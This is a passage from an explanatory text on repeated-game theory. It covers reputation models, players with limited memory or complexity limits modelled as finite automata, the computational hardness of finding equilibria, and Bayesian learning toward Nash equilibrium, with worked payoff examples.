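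Other games need a more elaborate crazy type, because some of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows are worse than the stage-game equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin divide such a game into three phases. In the long opening phase, everyone follows the punishments of the infinite game. In a short middle phase, the crazy player only records departures. In the final phase, he punishes an opponent who departed in the middle phase and otherwise plays the stage-game equilibrium. A rational opponent who fears even a small chance of this punishment behaves well in the middle phase, so good behaviour does not unravel from the end. The last two phases have a fixed length, so they hardly affect average payoffs in a long game.

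This is a serious objection for anyone who wanted reputation to reduce the number of equilibria, because it replaces the question of which equilibrium people will play with the question of which kind of irrationality they suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin still see some use in the approach. Someone willing to choose among forms of irrationality can argue for an equilibrium by pointing to the type that supports it. Tit-for-Tat is a plausible type. Kreps and colleagues call it simple and natural, and note that it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. A partner who exploits people at random and expects them to put up with it is much harder to believe in. No theorem can settle which types people suspect, but experimenters have since tested this in the laboratory.

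The Tit-for-Tat result is also stronger. Given the suspicion of Tit-for-Tat, every sequential equilibrium of a long game is mostly cooperative. Fudenberg and Maskin prove only that some equilibrium has the payoffs they want, and they choose the players' beliefs after unexpected moves to support it. Their full theorem fails if, for example, players take any unexpected move as proof that the other is sane. David Kreps objected that this might be the natural inference, since crazy types like behaving crazily and a sane player is therefore more likely to depart from expected play. Fudenberg and Maskin answered with a crazy type who occasionally moves at random in the middle phase. Every move in that phase is then possible, and a departure identifies the player as crazy.

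Slight doubt about when the game ends can be enough to sustain cooperation even if no player suspects another of irrationality, as in the folk theorem with uncertain length. An early version of that theorem, in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, gets the same range of payoffs when players always know the length to within one round. The published version specifies that the length's deviation from its expected value is exponentially small. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, finds much the same in partnerships where each partner privately knows a deadline by which the relationship must end. The partners can sustain cooperation even when their deadlines are very strongly correlated.

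### One firm and many customers

Which type the opponents suspect largely stops mattering if one player is long-lived and each opponent plays only once. The prisoner's dilemma can't show this, because a one-time partner defects even against a player known to cooperate. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, instead use a firm that chooses how much effort to make while each new customer chooses what to buy.

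| | Customer buys customised product | Customer buys standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort is always better for the firm in the current round. A customer wants the customised product only if high effort is at least as likely as low. If the firm is patient enough and everybody knows that it is rational, every payoff from 1 to 2 is an equilibrium payoff. The firm would most like to commit publicly to high effort and earn 2 in every round, but it cannot.

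Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed to high effort. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a sufficiently patient rational firm then earns close to 2, or more, in every Nash equilibrium. They did this by limiting how often customers can buy the standard product from a firm that always makes high effort, if they can see that effort. A customer who buys the standard product must have thought high effort no more than 50 per cent likely. Seeing high effort therefore at least doubles the probability that the firm is committed, by Bayes' rule. Six such purchases raise it from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent, and a customer who thinks the firm is more than 50 per cent likely to be committed doesn't buy the standard product. So there can be at most six such purchases, though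 they can happen at any time.

By always making high effort the rational firm therefore gets 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. Its equilibrium payoff cannot be lower than what it could get this way. The worst case is that all six surprises come first, and Pei (2021), in *Lecture 2*, gives the corresponding general formula:

(1 − δ^T) × worst payoff + δ^T × commitment payoff,

where T is the greatest possible number of surprises. With T = 6 and δ = 0.99 the firm earns at least 1.88 per round on average. Customers need never become convinced that the firm is committed. They only have to expect high effort.

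This argument doesn't depend on which other types customers suspect. Even if they give large probabilities to strange types of firm, the count of surprises depends only on the 1 per cent. This is the best answer to Fudenberg and Maskin's objection, but it works only because each customer considers a single purchase. The argument is harder to extend to two long-lived players, because Ben may not choose his best immediate response to a committed Anna if he fears what she would do later. Mailath and Samuelson describe a solution by Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas, in which the committed player punishes disobedience with longer and longer strings of the harshest action. No finite automaton can play this strategy, so it is an odd one to suspect in an opponent of limited ability. Mailath and Samuelson want a better model of which commitment types are likely.

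The bound can also fail against short-lived customers if the firm has no chance to show what it would do. Suppose each customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm can make an effort only if she buys. Customers who expect low effort don't buy, so they never see evidence against their expectation, and the firm earns nothing however patient it is.

### Why reputations fade

Customers usually cannot see effort, only reviews or breakdowns, which depend partly on luck. Suppose a good report follows high effort 90 per cent of the time and low effort 40 per cent of the time. A firm known to be rational can then earn at most 1.8 per round on average, because customers must punish bad reports to keep its effort high, and bad reports sometimes follow high effort. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended their bound to this case in 1992. If customers see a small chance that the firm is committed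 to high effort, a patient enough firm again earns nearly 2 per round on average in every equilibrium, more than it could without that doubt.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that such a reputation cannot last. If the firm is in fact rational, then in every Nash equilibrium the probability customers give to its being committed eventually goes to zero.

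To see why, suppose that customers never learned the firm's type. Even after endless reports, they would be unable to tell a rational firm from a committed one, so they would have to expect both to behave the same way. They would therefore buy the customised product whatever the latest report was. But a rational firm would then do better by saving effort, which contradicts what customers expect.

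The firm is tempted to make small lapses. Suppose customers think it 50 per cent likely that the firm is committed, and expect a rational firm to make high effort 99 times in 100. A committed firm then gets a bad report with probability 10 per cent and a rational one with probability 10.5 per cent, so a bad report lowers the firm's reputation only to about 49 per cent. One lapse barely harms the firm's reputation and saves it the effort. Many lapses, however, change the frequency of bad reports, and customers notice over time.

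The two theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial doubt and then consider firms patient enough to exploit it. Cripps and colleagues also fix the firm's patience and look at the distant future, when the remaining doubt is too small for that firm to exploit. The first theorem matters more to a founder deciding whether to build a good name, who cares about the early rounds, while the second can matter more to an outsider studying a relationship, who often doesn't know how old it is.

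The result depends on luck affecting what customers see. If they can see effort directly and the committed type never slips, one lapse reveals that the firm is not that type, and the threat of losing its whole reputation can keep it honest for ever. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, shows that the result still holds when the firm cannot see what customers think of it.

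### Observers with short records or small memories

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a theory of lasting reputations needs something to renew customers' uncertainty about the firm's type. One way is for the type to change occasionally, as when a business changes hands. Another is to assume that customers have less information or less ability to use it.

Mailath and Samuelson work through a simple case of a model by Qingmin Liu. Each customer sees, without error, only what the firm did in the previous round, and thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that the firm is committed to high effort. If the firm made high effort, she buys the customised product, and a rational firm takes advantage by making low effort. If it made low effort, she knows that it is rational. The firm then makes high effort half the time, and she buys the customised product with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), which is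 one third at δ = 0.75. Eventually the firm makes high effort again, and the cycle restarts because the next customer sees only that round.

In this equilibrium, the rational firm earns an average of 2, counted from the first round, the same as if it could commit to high effort. It does this by repeatedly building a good reputation and then exploiting it. Customers reason correctly and know that rational firms behave this way, but they buy anyway because enough firms are honest and the record is too short to tell the two types apart. Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz found similar cycles when customers see a longer but still limited record. The firm behaves well until its entire visible record is good, then immediately exploits its reputation.

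In these models something outside the customers shortens the record, whereas *Learning under Bounded Memory* (Monte, 2009) limits the observer's own memory. A policy maker takes advice from someone who is either loyal, and gives the right advice with a fixed probability above one half, or an opponent who wants the policy maker to go wrong. The policy maker has a fixed number of memory states. After each piece of advice he chooses which state to move to, and he remembers nothing else.

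With unlimited memory the policy maker eventually learns the truth, but with n memory states his belief stays within fixed bounds. If a loyal adviser is right with probability r, these bounds are the initial probability divided by (r/(1 − r))^(n − 1) and the initial probability multiplied by it. For example, if the policy maker initially thinks the adviser is 10 per cent likely to be loyal, r is 0.55 and n is 3, his estimate stays between 6.7 and 14.9 per cent however much advice he receives.

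The policy maker must be willing to move from one impression of the adviser to the next after a single observation, so neighbouring impressions can't be far apart. If the loyal adviser's record is noisy, one observation is weak evidence, and a few small steps don't change the policy maker's impression much. The adviser's reputation therefore never wears out, even if the two have exactly opposite interests.

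Monte's result assumes that the adviser can see the policy maker's current impression, and that the policy maker cannot commit in advance to a way of using his memory. The second assumption matters a good deal, since a person might do better with a fixed rule that sometimes ignores the evidence. It is still reasonable for describing somebody who forms coarse impressions and acts on them as they stand.

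### Observers who miss the pattern

An observer may also remember everything but interpret it with too simple a theory. In *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2011), short-lived players know how often each type of long-lived player takes each action on average, but treat every action as an independent draw with that frequency. This is correct for the commitment types, which behave the same way in every round, but not for the rational type, whose behaviour depends on what has happened so far. Jehiel and Samuelson imagine the short-lived players consulting a record of earlier games that lists only overall frequencies. The simplest theory that uses all the information in such a record is that each type's behaviour is constant.

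Their example of a tax authority shows what this mistake can cost.

| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority audits** | 4, −2 | 3, −1 |
| **Authority does not audit** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

A taxpayer prefers to be honest if the chance of an audit is above 80 per cent and to cheat if it is below. In the stage game's only equilibrium, the authority audits 80 per cent of the time, taxpayers cheat 20 per cent of the time, and the authority's average payoff is 3.2. The authority would not gain from being able to commit to a frequency of audits.

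If taxpayers suspect two commitment types, one that audits more than 80 per cent of the time and one that audits less, a rational authority can keep their estimate of the audit rate close to 80 per cent. When recent audits have pushed the estimate slightly above 80 per cent, the next taxpayer is honest, and the authority saves the cost of an audit. The estimate then falls below 80 per cent, the next taxpayer cheats, and the authority, which can predict this, audits. It collects nearly 4 in every round, more than in any equilibrium with fully rational taxpayers. The taxpayers are correct that the authority audits about four times in five, but they miss that it audits exactly when somebody cheats. They average about −1.6 each, twice the loss of 0.8 in the ordinary equilibrium.

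A patient firm can treat its customers in much the same way. It may first have to build its reputation by making high effort for a while, or its reputation may be good enough from the start. After that it mixes high and low effort so that each customer only just prefers the customised product, and its average payoff can approach 2.5. Its reputation survives because customers may stay unsure of its type for ever, even though they can see the whole history, since more data does not correct a theory that leaves out the pattern.

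Coarse reasoning can also benefit both players. In *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023), the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma have an incomplete record of past play. They sort situations into a few classes and expect the same behaviour throughout each class. Their beliefs about each other are therefore wrong, and under certain conditions these errors give them a reason to cooperate.

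## Theorems on limited memory, complexity and optimisation

Most players in the reputation models reason without limit and only suspect that someone else is limited. Other theorists have studied players whose limits are real. An unlimited player has more strategies to choose from than any real player could consider. According to Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, writing out the number of strategies for a 100-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

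A limit can help or harm cooperation, depending on its form. Players who prefer simple strategies have a reason to abandon the threats that make cooperation worthwhile. But if players cannot use strategies above a certain complexity, they may be able to cooperate even when they know which round is the last, because defecting at exactly the right moment is too complex for them.

### Strategies as machines

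A finite automaton, or machine, consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a move for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the partner's move. Rubinstein treats a machine as an abstract description of how a player thinks. Tit-for-Tat and Grim each need two states.

| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
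|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Friendly (start) | C | Friendly | Punishing |
| | Punishing | D | Punishing | Punishing |
| Tit-for-Tat | Friendly (start) | C | Friendly | Punishing |
| | Punishing | D | Friendly | Punishing |

The two machines differ in a single entry, the punishing player's next state when the partner cooperates.

When both players use machines, play eventually cycles. Two machines with two states each have only four combinations of states, so some combination must repeat by the fifth round, and play then repeats what followed it the first time. A player's long-run average payoff is the average over one cycle.

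Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that requiring players to use finite machines does not in itself change the folk theorem for patient players. Suppose again that Ben always cooperates while Anna defects every other round. Each can do this with a three-state machine that uses two states to keep track of the rounds and one for permanent punishment. Neither could raise their long-run average payoff by switching strategies, even to one that no finite machine can carry out.

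### Complexity as a cost

Rubinstein then assumed that each state in a player's machine slightly lowers the player's payoff in every round, whether or not the player uses it. The reduction is so small that a player will always accept extra states for a higher average payoff, but between two machines that earn the same average, the player prefers the one with fewer states.

This is enough to make Grim unstable. Suppose both players start by always cooperating, which takes one state. One of them notices that Always Defect also takes one state and earns 4, so both protect themselves by adopting Grim. Neither can then earn an average above 3. But while both cooperate, neither enters the punishing state, and one of them eventually drops it to save the fee. That player now always cooperates, and the partner can exploit this as before. Two Tit-for-Tat players have the same problem.

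Mistakes lead players to use the punishing state, but they can make this problem worse. If two Tit-for-Tat players occasionally make mistakes, cycles of retaliation lower their long-run average payoff to about 2. A player who always cooperates with a Tit-for-Tat partner avoids these cycles and earns nearly 3, with one state fewer.

A player will therefore keep a punishing state only if it also has a use in normal play. Rubinstein gives two examples.

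| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-off | Showing off (start) | D | Showing off | Cooperative |
| | Cooperative | C | Cooperative | Showing off |
| Give-and-take | Taking | D | Giving | Taking |
| | Giving | C | Taking | Taking |

Two show-off players both defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on. Each has a long-run average payoff of 3, because a single round does not affect the average of an infinite game. Neither player could do as well with a one-state strategy. Always Defect alternates between payoffs of 1 and 4 against a show-off player, for an average of 5/2, and a player who always cooperates earns 0 because the show-off player keeps defecting.

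The show-off machine is win-stay, lose-shift, except that it starts by defecting instead of cooperating. If both players started by cooperating, they would never use the defecting state and would drop it. Starting with defection keeps that state in use, and with it the threat to defect.

In give-and-take, one player starts by taking and the other by giving. They swap roles every round, so each alternates between 4 and 0 and averages 2. Hume's two farmers would be playing this way if they helped each other on alternate days. If a player fails to give, the partner keeps taking until he does. This threat needs no extra state, because taking is already part of the routine. Against this machine, Always Defect would average 1 and a player who always cooperated would average 1.5.

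Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out which of the folk theorem's payoffs remain possible in equilibrium when there is a tiny penalty for complexity. In the running example, the folk theorem allows every pair of average payoffs in a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). With the penalty, the equilibrium payoffs all lie on two lines that cross inside the region. Payoffs on the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) come from mixing mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and those on the line from (1, 3) to (3, 1) come from the players taking turns exploiting each other.

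Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If Ben's machine has m states, Anna never needs more than m. The only thing that matters to her in any round is which state his machine is in, so one reply for each state is enough. The same holds for Ben, so in equilibrium their machines are the same size.
2. Neither player uses the same state twice within a cycle. If one did, a player could leave out the rounds in between and save states without changing the average payoff.
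3. The players always change their moves together. Suppose Ben cooperates in two successive rounds, while Anna defects in one and cooperates in the next. Ben can use a single state for both rounds, because Anna's move shows him which one he is in. He would therefore switch to a smaller machine, so the original pair was not in equilibrium.

If each player has only two moves and both always change moves at the same time, they must either match in every round of the cycle or differ in every round. This rules out the arrangement that gives Anna an average of 3.5 and Ben 1.5.

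Rubinstein's original 1986 solution was stricter and excluded mutual cooperation altogether. It allowed players to replace their machines at any stage of the game. After the first round, show-off players no longer need the showing-off state, so they drop it and the threat disappears. Players keep only the states they return to repeatedly, so they can punish an offender only by moving to another part of the normal cycle.

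A cycle that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection doesn't protect cooperation, because a player who defects in a cooperative round faces nothing worse than a round of mutual defection, which was coming anyway. The equilibria that remain are permanent defection and taking turns. Rubinstein compares this with organisations and human abilities that decline when nobody uses them regularly.

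Golbeck (2005), in *Finite Automata to Represent Bounded Rationality*, objects that a theory meant to explain cooperation should not begin by eliminating Grim and Tit-for-Tat. Ho's simulation in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs* gives Rubinstein some support, since its evolving automata came to cooperate unless larger machines were penalised.

More seriously, the result depends on the details of the cost. Rubinstein and Abreu assume that a player would use a vastly larger machine for even a tiny gain in payoff, and that players choose their machines without randomising. Hernández and Solan instead charge a small amount for each state, let players randomise, and then let the charge shrink towards zero. Every feasible pair of payoffs above the minimax point can then again be reached in equilibrium.

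In their equilibria, the players first punish each other, which keeps the punishing states in use. They then play a long fixed sequence (the babbling phase) and finally settle into the target pattern, reusing some of the babbling states. A reused state has to accept either of two moves from the partner. If Anna knew which of Ben's states these were, she could exploit them, but his randomising hides them from her. She could find them using an enormous machine if memory did not lower her payoff. Here, a machine of that size would lower it by more than she would gain.

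If players dislike using memory but cannot randomise, the equilibrium payoffs are the ones Rubinstein and Abreu found. Letting players randomise when they do not mind using memory adds some payoffs, though Hernández and Solan do not know how many. A small dislike of complexity can therefore eliminate most of the folk theorem's outcomes or none of them, and there is little reason to think that one version fits real players better than the other.

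### Complexity as a ceiling

When the number of states is capped, players have no reason to use fewer than the cap allows. They can still punish, because Grim needs only two states, but they may be unable to count to the last round.

When two Grim players meet for exactly 100 rounds, either can earn more than 300 points only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the 100th, which earns 301. The partner makes the same move in every round, so a player can tell the rounds apart only by being in a different state in each, which takes 100 states. A player with 99 states could defect one round early but would then earn only 299. So with any limit from 2 to 99 states, two Grim players are in equilibrium and cooperate in every round. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the same result for Tit-for-Tat.

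A player with 100 states can count to the last round, so cooperation in every round is no longer an equilibrium. Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that near-complete cooperation is still possible in equilibrium. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits on states lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, some equilibrium gives average payoffs within 1/k of those from mutual cooperation. For k = 3 and a game of 1,000 rounds, assuming that is long enough, the limits could be anywhere from 10 states to a billion.

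The players achieve this by filling up each other's memory. The lecture slides describe how, following a later proof by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis:

1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a random string of Cs and Ds, which the slides call a business card.
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in their scores.
3. The players cooperate for a long stretch, and then each plays a string that combines the two cards. They repeat this until the end of the game. Anyone who gets the string wrong faces defection in all later rounds.

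Anna has to remember Ben's card for the rest of the game, and a machine can do this only by having separate states for each card Ben might have played. With d = 10 there are 1,024 possible cards. Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and the limit is a million states, a thousand times as many as Anna needs for counting alone. That leaves about 977 states per card, too few to count to the end of the game.

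Rubinstein calls the opening sequence "a password to heaven". By neglecting some cards, Anna could free enough states to count after others. But if Ben played a neglected card, she would fail the test and could lose hundreds of points for the chance of gaining one.

The opening takes 20 of the 1,000 rounds, so it barely affects the average payoff. A higher ceiling on the number of states requires a longer card, but each extra round doubles the number of possible cards. A card of 20 rounds is enough for a ceiling of a billion states, and the opening then takes 40 rounds.

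The opening takes up a large part of the game only if the ceiling on states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the ceiling is high enough, a player can have a separate state for every history of the partner's moves and can therefore carry out any strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds this takes 2^T − 1 states, or about 10^30 for 100 rounds. The ceiling then has no effect, and the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

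| Ceiling in a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds | Most cooperative equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 to T − 1 states | Cooperation in every round |
| T states or more, growing more slowly than exponentially with T | Cooperation in nearly every round, if T is large |
| 2^T − 1 states or more | Defection in every round |

Golbeck cites Papadimitriou and Yannakakis for a case between the last two rows, where the ceiling is 2^(cT) states. If c is small enough, some equilibria have average payoffs arbitrarily close to those from cooperation, even when the ceiling applies to only one player.

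Both players using Always Defect is an equilibrium under any limit on the number of states in their automata, so such a limit can allow cooperation in equilibrium but does not guarantee it. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman proved that the equilibrium payoffs of very long finite games approach the full set of folk theorem payoffs, provided that at least one player's limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds and neither limit is below that number. Under these conditions, a known last round no longer narrows down the outcomes.

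The equilibria with business cards are an implausible account of how people cooperate. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, patterns that work by exhausting a machine's capacity collapse under noise. One misread move during the opening would leave the players with different records of the cards, and both would end up defecting. It is also odd that players with limited memory could work out such an elaborate equilibrium. The case of fewer than T states is much more plausible, because it requires only that players do not keep an exact count of the rounds.

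### Players with unequal memories

A machine needs only one state to punish an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, but in other games, such as matching pennies, a punisher has to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. A machine must eventually repeat a cycle, and an opponent with a large enough memory can learn the cycle and then win every round.

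However, Elchanan Ben-Porath proved, in work that Neyman surveys, that a player with a larger machine gains no lasting advantage if its size grows more slowly than exponentially with the size of the smaller one. In matching pennies, a player needs on the order of 2^20 states, about a million, to gain a reliable advantage over a 20-state machine. The minimax payoffs in the folk theorem therefore still hold when players' memories differ moderately, and a person with a somewhat better memory can't push the other's payoff below that level.

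### Short recall

A player has bounded recall if each move depends only on the last m rounds. A limit on recall is different from a limit on the number of states. In the prisoner's dilemma a round can end in four ways, so a machine with 4^m states can play any strategy with recall m, but some very small machines need unlimited recall. Grim, for example, has only two states, but it needs unlimited recall if players recall only their partner's moves, the definition that Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin used. This is because a Grim player must go on punishing even if the partner has cooperated in all of the last m rounds. If players also recall their own moves, Grim needs a recall of only one round, since a Grim player who defected in the last round defects again.

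Short recall can also prevent players from recognising the last round, even when they know how long the game is. After many rounds of cooperation in a 100-round game, a player who recalls only the last ten rounds has the same information in round 50 as in round 100, and so cannot defect only in the last round.

Aumann and Sorin used bounded recall to describe the opponent, as in the reputation models. They studied games of common interest, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. Fudenberg and Maskin's game of helping and harming is an example, although the folk theorem allows its players to harm each other a quarter of the time.

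Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed rule with bounded recall. Aumann and Sorin proved that if such a game goes on long enough, it has equilibria in which the players don't randomise, and that all of these give payoffs close to the best outcome. Bounded recall matters because an opponent who has it cannot keep punishing a past move forever, so trying for the best outcome does no lasting damage.

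This is one of the few results in the field that rules out some equilibria but keeps the good ones. It doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 4 and so prefers that outcome to mutual cooperation.

### Settling for nearly the best

Roy Radner used ε-equilibrium, in which players accept slightly less than the highest possible payoff, to explain cooperation in finite games. In a game of T rounds, the one point a player can gain by defecting in the last round is worth only 1/T per round, or 0.01 when T is 100. Two Grim players who ignore differences of up to 0.01 per round will therefore cooperate throughout any game of at least 100 rounds. Measuring the gain per round partly answers the objection that the same tolerance would justify cooperating in a one-round game, because the gain there is 1 per round, too large for these players to ignore.

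When only one round is left, a player gains 1 in that round by defecting. Players who reconsider as they go, averaging payoffs over the remaining rounds, will therefore stop cooperating before the end. A threshold strategy cooperates until a chosen round, provided that the partner does too, and defects from then on.

Suppose the players ignore gains of up to 0.05 per round, and both cooperate until the last 19 rounds, when they defect. Either can gain at most 1 point, by defecting one round sooner, which averages exactly 0.05 over the 20 rounds remaining at that point. If they cooperated any longer, the possible gain would exceed their tolerance. They defect for 19 rounds however long the game is, so their average payoff per round is 2.62 in a game of 100 rounds and 2.96 in a game of 1,000.

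Tolerance gives a simpler account of cooperation in games with a known end than business cards do, and it allows for the breakdown near the finish. But the theory doesn't determine how much players will tolerate. Players can't be ignoring the gain from defecting only to save effort, since it takes little thought to see that defecting in the last round carries no penalty. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium for tolerant players.

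### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Limits on states or recall restrict which strategies players can carry out, but players also have to find a good strategy. Rubinstein explicitly left the effort of finding one out of his model. Golbeck cites Papadimitriou and Yannakakis for a general result that finding a best reply can be NP-complete, which means that the worst-case computing time of every known method grows explosively as the problem gets larger. Golbeck suggests that people may depart from the theory's predictions because the best strategy is too hard to compute.

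The folk theorem is easy to apply with two players. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two patient players hardly need to compute anything, because they can sustain cooperation by playing Grim.

With three or more players, punishers may have to randomise, and the calculations become much harder. In 2010 Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and four colleagues published a proof that no fast general method exists for finding even an approximate equilibrium of repeated games with three or more players, unless one also exists for one-shot games with two players. Computer scientists doubt that a fast method for the two-player games exists.

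Their proof takes a one-shot game and adds an extra player who profits whenever one of the others fails to make a best reply. In any equilibrium of the repeated version, the original players must at some point come close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. A fast method for finding equilibria of the repeated game would therefore also find a near-equilibrium of the one-shot game. They concluded that the folk theorem does not make equilibria easier to find in general, although it seems to provide a recipe for them.

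Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman replied in 2014 that a slight change in the model removes the difficulty. They assume that public-key encryption is secure and that all players, including any who try to cheat, have only realistic computing power and can keep private notes from one round to the next. The players can then agree on a secret source of random-looking moves. If one player departs from the agreed pattern, the others use this secret to coordinate a punishment that the offender cannot predict in any reasonable time. These punishments are easy to compute, so the players can find an approximate equilibrium quickly.

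The limit on computing power helps the players here, because a cheat who could break the code would escape punishment. The reply is convincing for computers, but three farmers who share a well are unlikely to punish a cheat with encrypted messages, so the objection of Borgs and colleagues still has some force for groups of people.

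## Theorems on learning: when players come to predict each other

Players who cannot compute an equilibrium may still be able to learn one. If they meet repeatedly, they can observe each other, revise their expectations and choose whatever looks best given those expectations. Whether this leads to an equilibrium depends first on what the expectations are about.

### Forecasting moves or forecasting strategies

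The oldest model of learning in games is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. A player counts how often the partner has made each move, treats those frequencies as the odds for the next round, and makes the best move against them. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection dominates cooperation, so the player defects in every round whatever the odds are.

Her forecasts can still be very accurate. Suppose Ben plays Tit-for-Tat. After 100 rounds he has cooperated only once, and she is 99 per cent confident that he will defect. She predicts his next move correctly but doesn't see that he defects because she does.

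Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains that fictitious play is equivalent to holding a narrow belief about the partner's whole strategy. The player acts like an impatient person who is certain that the partner cooperates with some fixed probability, whatever has happened so far, and is unsure only what that probability is. More patience would not change Anna's behaviour, because defecting now does not lower her later payoffs if Ben's later moves don't depend on hers.

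To see any point in cooperating, Anna has to think that what Ben does tomorrow may depend on what she does today. She therefore needs beliefs about his strategy, such as the probability of Grim that the threshold p* refers to. (Some learners form no beliefs at all and simply repeat what has paid well, and researchers study them mostly by simulation.)

### Two pairs with different opinions

Suppose every player thinks their partner uses either Grim or Always Defect, and δ = 0.75, so p* = 1/6. Anna and Ben each think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other plays Grim. Carla and Dan each think the chance is 10 per cent. The table gives expected totals in the original payoffs.

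| Own strategy | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect | Expected total at 30 per cent | Expected total at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 12 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Always Defect | 7 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

No other strategy does better than the better of these two. A player who wants to learn about the partner can cooperate once, then defect forever if the partner defected, as Grim prescribes.

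Anna and Ben both play Grim. In round 1 each sees the other cooperate, which a player of Always Defect would never do, so by Bayes' rule each raises the probability that the other plays Grim from 30 per cent to 100. They cooperate from then on and expect 12 points each.

Carla and Dan both defect. A Grim player would not defect in round 1, so each lowers their estimate of the chance that the other plays Grim from 10 per cent to zero. They expect 4 points each. Both now correctly believe that the other plays Always Defect, and every later round confirms it. But each would have played Grim if they had thought the other more than 17 per cent likely to do so. Nothing either of them sees can reveal this, so they have no reason to reconsider.

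If Anna meets Dan, she cooperates and he defects, so she loses a point and learns that he is a defector. He learns that she was playing Grim and that he could have expected 12 points instead of 7 by cooperating. He would have cooperated had he known this beforehand, but now she will never cooperate again.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who know their own payoffs, see all past moves, and start with beliefs about the others' strategies. Each player plays a best reply to his beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule. The players need not know each other's payoffs or take each other to be rational. The main condition, called the grain of truth, is that each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under this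 condition the players' forecasts eventually become accurate, and from some round on play is very close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The first step of the argument, about forecasts, builds on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose Anna assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to Ben's actual strategy, which involves no randomising. Then there can be at most six rounds in which Ben makes a move that she thought no more than 50 per cent likely, the same limit as on the number of times customers can distrust a firm that always makes high effort. Similarly, there can be at most 43 rounds in which she gives his actual move a probability of 90 per cent or less, so eventually she gives it more than 90 per cent in every round.

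In an example from Kalai and Lehrer, forecasts improve more gradually. Each player uses Grim, but may plan to quit, meaning to start defecting in a particular round even if nobody has defected yet. Suppose Anna thinks there is a one-half probability that Ben will never quit. If he does plan to quit, she thinks there is an even chance he will do so in any given round, provided he has not already.

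| Rounds of cooperation so far | Anna's probability that Ben never quits | Her probability that he quits next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

If Ben quit with probability h in each round, then at δ = 0.75 cooperating until he quit would be worth 3/(0.25 + 0.75h) to Anna, and defecting at once would be worth 7 − 3h. Both are worth 6 when h is one third, and cooperating is better when h is lower. Anna's estimate of h starts at a quarter and falls, so she never quits. If Ben holds the same beliefs, he never quits either.

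Different beliefs could have led them to defect. If Anna is nearly sure that Ben will quit in round 20, she may plan to quit in round 19, and once she does, both defect for ever. Whatever probabilities the players give to the possible quitting dates, some strategy of this kind is always a best reply, so two players who give positive probability to every such strategy satisfy the grain of truth condition. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever from some round on.

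The second step, from accurate forecasts to equilibrium, needs some care because players learn only about situations that arise. Suppose Carla and Dan now both use a suspicious version of Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies the partner. Each assigns a probability of 10 per cent to the other using this strategy and 90 per cent to the other using Always Defect. They defect in every round, and their estimates never change because both strategies produce the same moves as long as nobody cooperates. They are not playing a Nash equilibrium, since either would gain by cooperating until the other followed. But their moves are the same as those of two players who use Always Defect, which is an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's proof makes the same kind of substitution in general. Where a player is wrong about how the opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes, the proof replaces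 the opponent's actual response with the one the player expects. Play doesn't change, and the altered strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

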